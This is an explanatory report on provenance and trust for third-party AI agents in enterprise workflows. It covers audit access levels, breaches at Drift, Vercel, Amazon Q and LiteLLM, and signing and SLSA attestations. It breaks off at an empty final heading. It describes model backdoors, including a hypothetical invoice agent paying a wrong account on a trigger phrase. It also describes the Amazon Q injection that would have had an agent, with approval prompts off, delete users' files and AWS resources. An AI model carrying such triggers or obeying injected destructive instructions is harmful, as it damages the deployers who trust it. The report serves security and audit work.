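# Provenance and trust for third-party AI agents in enterprise workflows

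## What is a third-party AI agent made of, and who can inspect it?

A third-party AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending mail or changing a customer record, and that an organisation obtains from another firm. The organisation that uses the agent is the deployer, and the firm that sells or publishes it is the supplier. The supplier has usually bought or downloaded much of the agent, including a model from an AI laboratory, software libraries, and connections to other companies' services. Provenance is the record of where each component came from and how its maker produced it.

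*Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026), a post by an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, reports that 74% of organisations with 500 or more employees had deployed at least one AI agent by April 2026. The figure covers agents of all kinds, including those built in-house.

A deployer that gives an outside firm's agent access to its mail and accounts needs to know which general model (the base model) the agent's own model derives from, what data was used in training, which tools and permissions the agent has, and whether the model contains a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input (the trigger) is present. How much the deployer can find out depends mostly on which parts of the agent it can access.

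### The parts of an invoice agent

Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler with 300 employees buys an agent to process the invoices it receives. The agent's parts are typical.

The agent is built around a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The supplier started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In this case, the data were old invoices paired with the correct bookings. The fine-tuned model runs on the supplier's servers, so the wholesaler never holds a copy of its weights.

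A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around it, turns that text into actions. For example, when an invoice arrives in the accounts mailbox, the scaffold extracts its text, adds standing instructions and a list of tools, and passes everything to the model. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that looks up a purchase order. If the model outputs a request for that lookup, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs an instruction to book the bill or refer it to a clerk.

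The agent reaches its tools through two servers, one for mail and one for accounting. Both use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools run by a separate server. Each server sends the scaffold a list of its tools with a written description of each, and the model chooses tools based on those descriptions.

The last part is the OAuth grant, a permission that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password. When an administrator at the wholesaler clicked "allow" on a consent screen, the mail provider issued the supplier a token that opens the mailboxes for stated purposes, such as reading and sending mail. Nobody at the wholesaler has to approve access again for each invoice.

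| Part | Who made it | Who can change it | What the wholesaler can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An AI laboratory | The laboratory, but only by publishing a new version | Its name, if the supplier gives it |
| Fine-tuned model | The supplier | The supplier, at any time | Its answers |
| Scaffold | The supplier, using open-source libraries | The supplier, at any time | A settings page, perhaps a log of actions |
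| Mail MCP server | An independent developer | The developer, by a new release; the supplier, which runs the copy | The published code, but not the running copy |
| Accounting MCP server | The maker of the accounting software | That same company | The tool list and the entries in the books |
| OAuth grant | The wholesaler's administrator, at the supplier's request | The administrator, who can revoke it | The permissions granted, and usually a log of their use |

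The wholesaler can clearly see only the part it made itself. Commercial products are similarly opaque. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Twenty supported MCP. Twenty-three were fully closed, and the other seven published only the scaffold or the framework around the model.

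The invoice agent is in one respect easier to examine than most agents in the index, nearly all of which ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of those models, so a supplier that builds on them cannot inspect the weights either. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, selects a model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. The customer fills in prompt templates and sets tool permissions. Staufer and colleagues note that the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and that HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use the agents they build.

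The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) places almost none of the risk in the model and nearly all of it in the scaffold and whatever the scaffold connects to. This is plausible for everyday mishaps, since a model with no mail tool cannot leak mail. But the article gives no measurements to support the claim, and it draws on a report by Reco, which sells security software for agents. A model with a backdoor could also do damage through a sound scaffold, using permissions that the deployer granted on purpose.

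### How agents arrive

Some agents are added to software that a firm already uses. According to The Hacker News, Slack Code launched in August 2026 and lets a user tag a coding agent into any Slack conversation, where it reads the shared context, writes code and submits it for merging. Because the firm doesn't need to buy anything new, no purchase review takes place.

Other agents are partly the deployer's own work: it writes the instructions and sets the limits on a supplier's platform, while the model, the servers and the connectors remain the supplier's. The invoice agent belongs roughly here, because the wholesaler connects its own accounts and decides which bills need a clerk's approval. (IDC would put it in a separate class of standalone products.)

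A firm with engineers can also build an agent from open components. This option lets it inspect the most, though often not the whole agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 17 of the 20 teams in its detailed case studies had written their own scaffold and called a model directly through its provider's interface, but in its small survey, about 60% of deployed agents used somebody else's framework. A team that writes its own scaffold can read all of that code, but it can't inspect the model unless it runs an open-weight one itself.

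There are few independent figures on how common each route is. The closest come from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025. Among firms using agentic AI, 65% had bought external or ready-to-use systems, 12% had developed theirs in-house, 10% had outsourced the development and 13% did not know. Only 59 firms answered that question, so the 65% could be off by 12 percentage points or more. In follow-up interviews, few businesses could say what agentic AI was. The survey also does not separate agents that came with existing software from agents that the firm configured. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that free-to-use and purchased software were the most common ways industries adopt AI, but that finding covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

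IDC (2026) divides agents more finely, into four classes: agents inside existing applications, standalone third-party products, agents configured on low-code platforms, and custom-built agents. In March 2026, it asked 1,007 respondents what share of the agents they planned to use that year fell into each class, and each share was close to a quarter. In its June post, IDC adds that agents inside applications and low-code agents have the largest installed base and are growing fastest, while custom-built agents are growing slowest. The post is written for software vendors and urges them to supply agents. The near-even split in the March survey suggests that any lead is modest.

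In finance, by contrast, only 15% of firms were buying agents off the shelf, while 33% were developing their own and 49% were combining in-house work with suppliers' products, according to a survey by the consultancy Capgemini reported in Computer Weekly.

The Hacker News makes a stronger claim than any of these, saying that inherited and configured agents make up the "overwhelming majority" of adoption. Neither it nor Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026), the vendor's own summary of the underlying report, gives a number. The surveys support only the weaker claim that outside suppliers provide at least part of most agents. Nobody has a reliable count of how many agents appeared in an update.

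That gap in the count matters because a deployer cannot inspect an agent it has not noticed. Reco counted about 1,280 third-party products containing AI in the environments it studied. About 282 of them were behind single sign-on, the central company login that normally lets an IT department see what staff use. Reco has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells a remedy. Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, reports that the company's usage data came from 62 large enterprises, so the data may not apply to a firm of the wholesaler's size.

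### Levels of access

Researchers who audit AI systems classify inspections by what the inspector can access. With black-box access, the inspector can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights, the intermediate values it computes, and the ability to fine-tune it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a further kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

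An open-weight model's weights do not include records of its training data, so anyone who downloads the model may still know almost nothing about that data.

| Question | Queries only | Files and weights | Supplier's build and training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which base model? | Partly: compare answers with those of known models | Largely: compare weights with published ones | Yes, if the records are true |
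| What training data? | Barely: text the model repeats word for word | Barely: hints that a given text was in the data | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Which tools and permissions? | Partly: what the agent attempts in tests | Largely: the scaffold's code and tool list | Yes, including who at the supplier holds the tokens |
| Any backdoor? | Only if a test happens to contain the trigger | Partly: search inside the model, with no guarantee | Partly: look for planted examples in the data |

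The first column is mostly discouraging, but the wholesaler can check permissions without the supplier's help by reading the OAuth grant in its own mail settings. Backdoors are the hardest to check. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this makes black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors. With the weights, a tester can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output and use the results to search for suspicious inputs.

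With a hosted agent, even if the supplier lent the wholesaler a copy of the weights for a week, the wholesaler would have no simple way of knowing whether the same weights process next month's invoices. The table does not show this difficulty.

A deployer's access often falls between the first two columns. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a grey-box investigator as having the logs, the prompts in force and the record of tool calls, but not the weights or the training data. The wholesaler may have even less access. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten provided detailed traces of their actions, and for many of the enterprise products, public information did not show whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

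Papers use different terms for an auditor's level of access, or define the same terms differently, which matters when a supplier cites an audit. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* counts the training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues keep it separate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) avoids the problem by pairing each level of model access with a stated amount of information, from "minimal" to "comprehensive". A deployer told of a "white-box audit" should therefore ask whether the auditor saw the training data.

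A 300-person wholesaler probably cannot inspect the model inside a third-party agent at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators of the leading AI companies rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic training documentation, and that developers decide what they do receive. The wholesaler has less bargaining power than those evaluators. However, only the wholesaler sees the agent work on its invoices, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users often observe behaviour that never emerges in controlled tests.

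### Integrity, origin and good behaviour

Calling a component "verified" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. For the mail server in the example, it can mean that the supplier's copy is identical to the file the developer released, that the developer really did release that file, or that the program does nothing harmful with the mail.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and comparing hashes shows whether two files are the same. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the supplier's copy produces the hash that the developer published, nobody has altered the copy since the developer computed that hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the program is safe, because it may have been malicious from the start. An intruder who can replace a file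 on a download page can also often replace the hash printed beside it.

Digital signatures help establish where a file came from. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The developer computes a signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since, but the signer could be someone who stole the key.

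The same method works for an agent's messages. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents they studied that signed its web requests, so a site receiving an order could confirm which agent sent it. The site could not tell from the signature whether the order was sensible or whether the user wanted it.

The wholesaler can run neither check on the invoice agent's hosted model, because it doesn't have the model file. It has to rely on what the supplier states, which can include a list of components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends it to models and datasets. The invoice agent's AIBOM might name the base model, the invoice data used in fine-tuning and the release of the mail server. A hash beside an entry ties the name to a particular file, and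 a signature on the whole list shows who vouches for it. The supplier can still leave something out, or be wrong about what it bought.

There is no comparably short test for whether an agent behaves well. Testing that requires trials of the whole agent with its tools connected, and few suppliers publish any. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had a system card (a published account of tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three agents. HubSpot named an outside company that had tried to break into Breeze, but did not publish the method or results.

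## How have outside suppliers' agents exposed the companies that installed them?

Attackers reached companies through trusted suppliers well before anyone sold AI agents. In the best-known case, Russian intelligence officers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, a Texas firm whose Orion software monitors corporate networks, and hid a remote entry point in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed those updates and sent them out in the spring of 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one, and the intruders then broke further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network.

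The XZ Utils attacker got in by winning the maintainer's trust. XZ Utils is a free compression program found on most Linux systems, and for years one overstretched volunteer maintained it. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with hidden code that let the holder of a secret key run commands on an affected machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. He published his finding on 29 March 2024, before most Linux distributions had adopted the new versions, and no victims are known.

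An attacker can reach a company through its agent's supplier by tampering with the supplier's software. An attacker who gets into the supplier's servers may not need to do this, because the supplier usually also holds tokens that give access to its customers' mail and records.

### Stolen tokens: Drift and Context.ai

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held an OAuth token for each company's account at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, so that it could log conversations and look up contacts.

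The attack began in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where firms store and share source code. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had access from March to June 2025. The Record reports that the attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud account and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

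The thefts from customers began on 8 August or earlier and continued until at least 18 August. According to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first ran queries that counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce, then exported these records in bulk. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google's researchers think the attacker mainly wanted these credentials. People paste passwords into support tickets, and each password could give access to another system.

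The attacker used genuine tokens rather than a flaw in Salesforce, so the queries arrived as requests from an application that the customer had approved. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, and customers who checked them could see the Drift connection running exports under unfamiliar program names.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts, and that every token stored in Drift was suspect. Google did not explain in its advisory how the theft was first discovered.

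Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By the time Salesloft published Mandiant's findings in September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number is probably somewhere in between, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some affected companies may have kept quiet.

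The breach came through the supplier's credentials. Drift's model played no role, and the attacker did not need to interact with the chat agent. The invoice agent's supplier holds a similar token for the wholesaler's mailboxes, and someone who stole it could use it in the same way while the agent continued to book invoices correctly.

The victims in the Drift case had chosen the product, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, had no contract with Context.ai, the supplier whose tokens let an attacker in. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an "AI Office Suite" in which agents built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear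 to have let that grant take effect.

The attack then unfolded over about two months:

- **February 2026.** Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login tokens, infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) credits this finding to the security firm Hudson Rock and to CyberScoop, and adds that the employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention the malware.
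- **March.** The attacker entered Context.ai's AWS account and took users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai noticed the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, shut the product down and warned one customer. It did not realise that the tokens had gone too.
- **March and April.** With one of those tokens the attacker took over the Vercel employee's Google account, and from there the employee's Vercel account. That led into Vercel's internal systems, where the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include database passwords and access keys.
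- **19 April.** Vercel and Context.ai both went public. Context.ai had learned of the token theft only from Vercel's information and some further checking of its own.

Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back. The attacker obtained only variables without that mark, but Trend Micro notes that the setting was off by default, so a customer had to switch it on for each password.

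Nobody has published the total number affected in this case. Vercel (2026) first identified a "limited subset" of customers and later a small number of additional accounts, and it closed the incident on 16 October without giving a figure. It also warned that the wider compromise of Context.ai's application could affect hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel did not disclose how it had noticed the intruder. One customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he had kept only in Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, but if he is right, at least one stolen key was in circulation nine days before Vercel told anyone.

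Accounts written in the first two days may have the dates wrong. Trend Micro originally dated the first compromise to June 2024 and said the attacker had access for 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the start to February 2026 and withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed secrets across the whole platform.

The supplier's credentials failed here too, but Vercel could have blocked the attack by restricting which outside applications its employees could connect. A purchasing review would not have caught the risk, because Vercel had bought nothing from the supplier. Vercel's customers had even less chance of stopping the attack, since most had probably never heard of Context.ai.

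### Tampered releases: Amazon Q and LiteLLM

Many programmers use Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programming, through an extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. According to Amazon's security bulletin, one of the automated jobs that build the extension had a GitHub token with more permissions than the job needed. An outsider used that token to add code to the extension's public GitHub repository on 13 July 2025. Amazon shipped the change to users four days later in version 1.84.0.

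The added code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with its approval prompts switched off and give it instructions in English. The agent was to delete the user's files, returning the computer to a near-factory state, and then delete the user's AWS resources. The extension had nearly a million installations. Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and reported no damage to customers. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

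Outside researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, six days after the release, and Amazon published a clean version the next day. The release process had failed, and Amazon had published under its own name a change that nobody there had approved. The extension's model was intact, and if the code had run, the model would have carried out the deletions by following instructions. Such an attack is hard to scan for because a tool that looks for known malicious code has little to match in a paragraph of ordinary English.

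Amazon wrote the extension itself, but many suppliers build their scaffolds from other people's packages. One popular package, LiteLLM, lets a program call more than 100 models through a single interface, so it often runs where a company keeps its access keys for those models. The wholesaler's invoice agent could depend on LiteLLM without anyone at the wholesaler knowing.

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they got in through Trivy, a tool that searches software for known weaknesses. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system had not "pinned" it to a fixed version, so the system fetched whatever version was newest. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's founders describe what they believe happened next. The scanner ran in the same environment as every other step of the build, and the passwords for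 publishing releases were stored there as plain settings. The attackers took them and on 24 March uploaded two malicious versions straight to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers download Python software.

A mistake by the attackers exposed them. The second version included a file that ran every time Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. At FutureSearch, an AI company that had installed it, each copy started more copies until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes malware that stole credentials and spread through clusters of servers. FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded a GitHub discussion of the problem, and someone with control of the owner's account closed it.

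Dholakia and Jaff say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes but don't give the number of victims. That estimate may be too low, because *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security vendor Integrity360, places FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, companies running its official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected because that image used pinned versions.

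After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build, replaced its credentials and began work on signing its releases. In October an attacker got LiteLLM's system to sign the malware.

The October attack started with an agent platform that LiteLLM ran for its own use. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when somebody at the company accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key. Colleagues quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to submit code for review, and LiteLLM had given them the organisation owner's personal token, with no limits on it. This gave the attacker the owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's code, which they used to steal two engineers' tokens.

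Normally an engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account, locked to a device in the office, approves it. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could do it between them. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to override the protections on the release system and pointed it at a lookalike copy of the code, under the name "Berri-AI" where the real one is "BerriAI". One stolen token then started the release and the other approved it. (Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the approval rule anyway.)

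Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported it at 12:06, according to *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026). LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. By then it had about 49,000 downloads, according to an analysis by the cloud-security firm Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so that figure is not a count of organisations. Some organisations certainly lost credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to.

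In March, a dependency failed and exposed LiteLLM's release credentials. In October, the first failure was a leaked key, and LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A deployer that checked the release's origin would have correctly confirmed that it came from LiteLLM, but would still have installed malware.

### Theft at the companies that run the model

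Many agent suppliers run their models on computers rented from a hosting firm, so everything the agent reads passes through that firm's servers. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported that attackers had been copying customers' prompts inside three hosting firms, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

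Dragos found the thefts by planting unique web links and login credentials in about two million prompts, which it sent out between July and November, and waiting for somebody to use them. In the largest of the three breaches, the bait was a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, to one hosting firm, so any use of a key identified the firm that had lost it. The attacker also obtained keys from requests that the firm rejected before they reached a model, which suggests that the copying happened where traffic first arrived. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attacker also copied real customers' prompts, which went through the same servers at the same time.

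Some of the stolen prompts had a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which means the host promises not to store them. That promise does little to stop an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive. OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many hosting firms, removed the three from its platform and notified all potentially affected customers. The Hacker News gives no count of those customers.

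In other cases, bait links were opened without any break-in. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, including links in prompts that Dragos had sent to American firms that host the same models. A supplier that picks an American host may therefore still be sending its customers' text to the model's developer, and the customers could not tell.

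A smaller incident the same month did expose agents directly. On 8 November an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that the hosting firm NEAR AI uses to run its models. NEAR AI (2026) reports that the intruder retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an old system, and account details of about 100 users. The intruder could also have watched requests that customers had sent in a "confidential" mode. The flaw was again in a dependency, this time one used by the company that ran the model.

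### The part that failed

| Case | Part that failed | Known reach | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Supplier's credentials | More than 700 organisations possibly affected, 22 confirmed | Not in Google's advisory |
| Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026 | Supplier's credentials; Vercel's Google settings | No total published | Context.ai saw the intrusion but missed the token theft |
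| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Release process | Nearly a million installations, no reported damage | Outside researchers |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Dependency, then release credentials | No total published | A user whose machine crashed |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key, then release process | About 49,000 downloads | An outside researcher |
| Three hosting firms, July to November 2026 | Hosting firms' servers | No total published | Researchers using bait |
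| NEAR AI, November 2026 | Hosting firm's dependency | 18 agents, about 100 users | NEAR AI |

No known enterprise breach has come from a backdoor in a model's weights. Every attack in the table could have been carried out with a clean model. Attackers have published model files that package ordinary malware with the weights, and the malware runs when someone opens the file. They have also published malicious MCP servers, which attack through the agent's tools. The record so far fits the argument in *The Third-Party Agent Problem* that the danger lies mostly in the scaffold and its connections.

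One likely reason is that attackers have easier options than planting a backdoor in a model. A stolen token works immediately, and an attacker who steals the tokens a supplier stores together can get into the account of every customer they belong to. Someone who plants a backdoor has to get a supplier to adopt the model, wait for a deployer to connect it to something valuable, and then get the trigger into the model's input.

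The other possibility is that nobody would have noticed. Investigators pieced together the Drift and LiteLLM attacks from logs, where exports or code changes that nobody had ordered stood out. A backdoor's effects might not. If the invoice agent paid the wrong bank account whenever a certain phrase appeared on a bill, the log would show an agent paying a bill, and the wholesaler would most likely blame an ordinary model error.

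## What do signatures and build attestations prove?

A conventional signature is worthless once somebody steals the private key, so the developer must keep that key safe for years. Even if the key stays safe, a maintainer's signature does not link the published package to its source code, as GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) points out. A customer who has read the code on GitHub still can't tell whether the maintainer built the package from it.

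For these reasons npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, introduced signatures that the build process generates and that need no long-lived key. Largely the same tools can sign a model's weights.

### From source code to installed package

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent's mail server keeps the code on GitHub and publishes each release on npm. The signing goes through Sigstore, a free open-source project with backing from Google, Red Hat and others. A release passes through six steps:

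1. The developer commits a change to the source code. The commit has its own hash, which identifies that exact version of the code.
2. GitHub's build service starts a temporary machine, fetches the commit and runs the project's build script.
3. The service gives the job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, script and branch the job belongs to.
4. Sigstore's software creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and returns a certificate, valid only briefly, that binds the key to that identity. The software signs a statement containing the package's hash and discards the private key.
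5. The software enters the signature and the certificate in a public log, which accepts additions but no changes.
6. The consumer checks that the signature fits the package, that the certificate comes from Sigstore and names the expected identity, and that the entry is in the log. Here the consumer is the agent's supplier, because the supplier runs the mail server.

Sigstore's *Overview* says these checks together show that the package comes from its expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since.

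There is no stored key to steal, but anyone who obtains a live token can get a certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the certificate authority relies on a valid token from a trusted provider. The log would contain any signature made with that certificate, but this helps only if someone is watching the log. The last step, verification, is also easy to skip. On npm, for example, consumers check a package's attestations by running a separate command, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*.

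The statement in step 4 is an attestation, and it normally follows the in-toto format. The *Statement layer specification* for in-toto gives the statement three main parts: a subject, which lists files by name and hash; a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim; and the predicate, which is the claim itself.

An attestation can cover any stage of the work. A guest post for SLSA (2023) illustrates this with an imaginary program. One attestation records which commit the build started from. Another records that the commit passed a code review, with a link to the review and the time, and a third lists the tests and their results. The build service then records the repository and branch it used and the hash of the finished file. The project's owners also sign a policy, which in-toto calls a layout, that states who may perform each step and what that step may use and produce. A verifier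 compares the attestations with the layout and, if they comply, signs a single summary.

The wholesaler won't check the attestations for every library in an agent, but it could check a summary from a verifier it trusts. Even then, a review attestation shows only that somebody recorded a pass, and the reviewer may have barely looked at the code.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well a build resists tampering and how hard its record is to forge. Its *Build* track defines three levels above zero.

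| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build service made the package | Honest mistakes; the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

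Level 2 helps against impostors because someone who publishes a fake package under a similar name cannot produce an attestation that points to the real repository.

However, a build runs libraries, test tools and scripts that other people wrote as well as the developer's own code, and at Level 2 any of these might be able to interfere with the result. Level 3 of the SLSA specification requires the build service to prevent this. A build must not be able to reach the secrets used to sign its record or influence another build that runs at the same time or later. This rule also covers caches, where build services keep downloaded libraries to make later builds faster. The finished package has to be the same whether or not the build used the cache.

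GitHub states that its attestations alone give Level 2. A project can reach Level 3 by moving its build into a reusable workflow, which is a shared build script that the project calls but doesn't write. The project must then trust whoever controls that script.

A level covers one package and not the libraries inside it, so a mail server at Level 3 can contain a library with no attestation. The levels are also harder to use with commercial software because there is no public repository to compare the package with. The customer has to judge the supplier's own claims, and the specification offers no solution to a malicious closed-source supplier.

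Most packages have no attestation to check. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined the latest release of each package in four large registries and found attestations for 2.0% to 6.6% of them, depending on the registry. The share is much higher among packages in active development. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages that release regularly and found provenance on at least one release for 43% of those on npm and 40% on PyPI.

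A missing attestation can still be a warning if earlier releases had one. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's account. Releases uploaded this way bypass the project's build service, so they can lack the usual attestation. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, can be set to refuse any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one.

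Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on 1,997 packages. It blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because maintainers had manually published fixes for older versions. Only 17.5% of the packages in a census of npm malware reports had any earlier evidence for the setting to use. A cruder rule, refusing every release less than a day old, looks better on these figures. It would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases in a replay of 12 known attacks.

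### Signing a model's weights

A model usually arrives as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, and others hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. A signature should cover every file, because an attacker could alter a settings file without changing the weights.

The standard method is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes, signs the list and saves the list and its signature in a separate file. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

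The specification accepts several kinds of key, including Sigstore's short-lived keys, a company's own certificates and self-signed certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so a deployer told that a model is "signed" should ask whose key signed it and how the supplier knows this.

It is hard to say how many publishers sign their models. NVIDIA is the clearest case, since it signs the models in its NGC catalogue (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer announced version 1.0 of the signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). People at Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel also contributed to the specification, but that doesn't mean their companies sign the models they release. The software still looks young. The October 2025 release, Sigstore's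 *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "alpha", which developers use for early test versions.

Even when a laboratory signs its weights, many users run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Often a third party makes and publishes this copy. The laboratory's signature doesn't cover it, because quantizing changes every hash. The third party can sign the copy, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign a copy with a backdoor.

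Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no weights. For each of the other 198, the publisher's records were not enough for an outsider to recreate the published file exactly, because they did not fully describe the software environment used to make it.

For the invoice agent, model signing is mainly useful to the supplier. If the laboratory signed the base model, the supplier can verify its download before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the supplier has to sign the new files. If the wholesaler ran those files on its own computers, it could check the signature each time it loaded the model.

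Because the supplier hosts the model, though, the wholesaler can't check it against a signature. The supplier could send a valid signature for one model and process the invoices with another. The wholesaler can't check the supplier's copy of the mail server either. Nor can it identify the model from its answers, since no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version, according to Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The wholesaler would need evidence from the supplier's server about what it is running, which remote attestation is meant to provide.

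### The TanStack compromise

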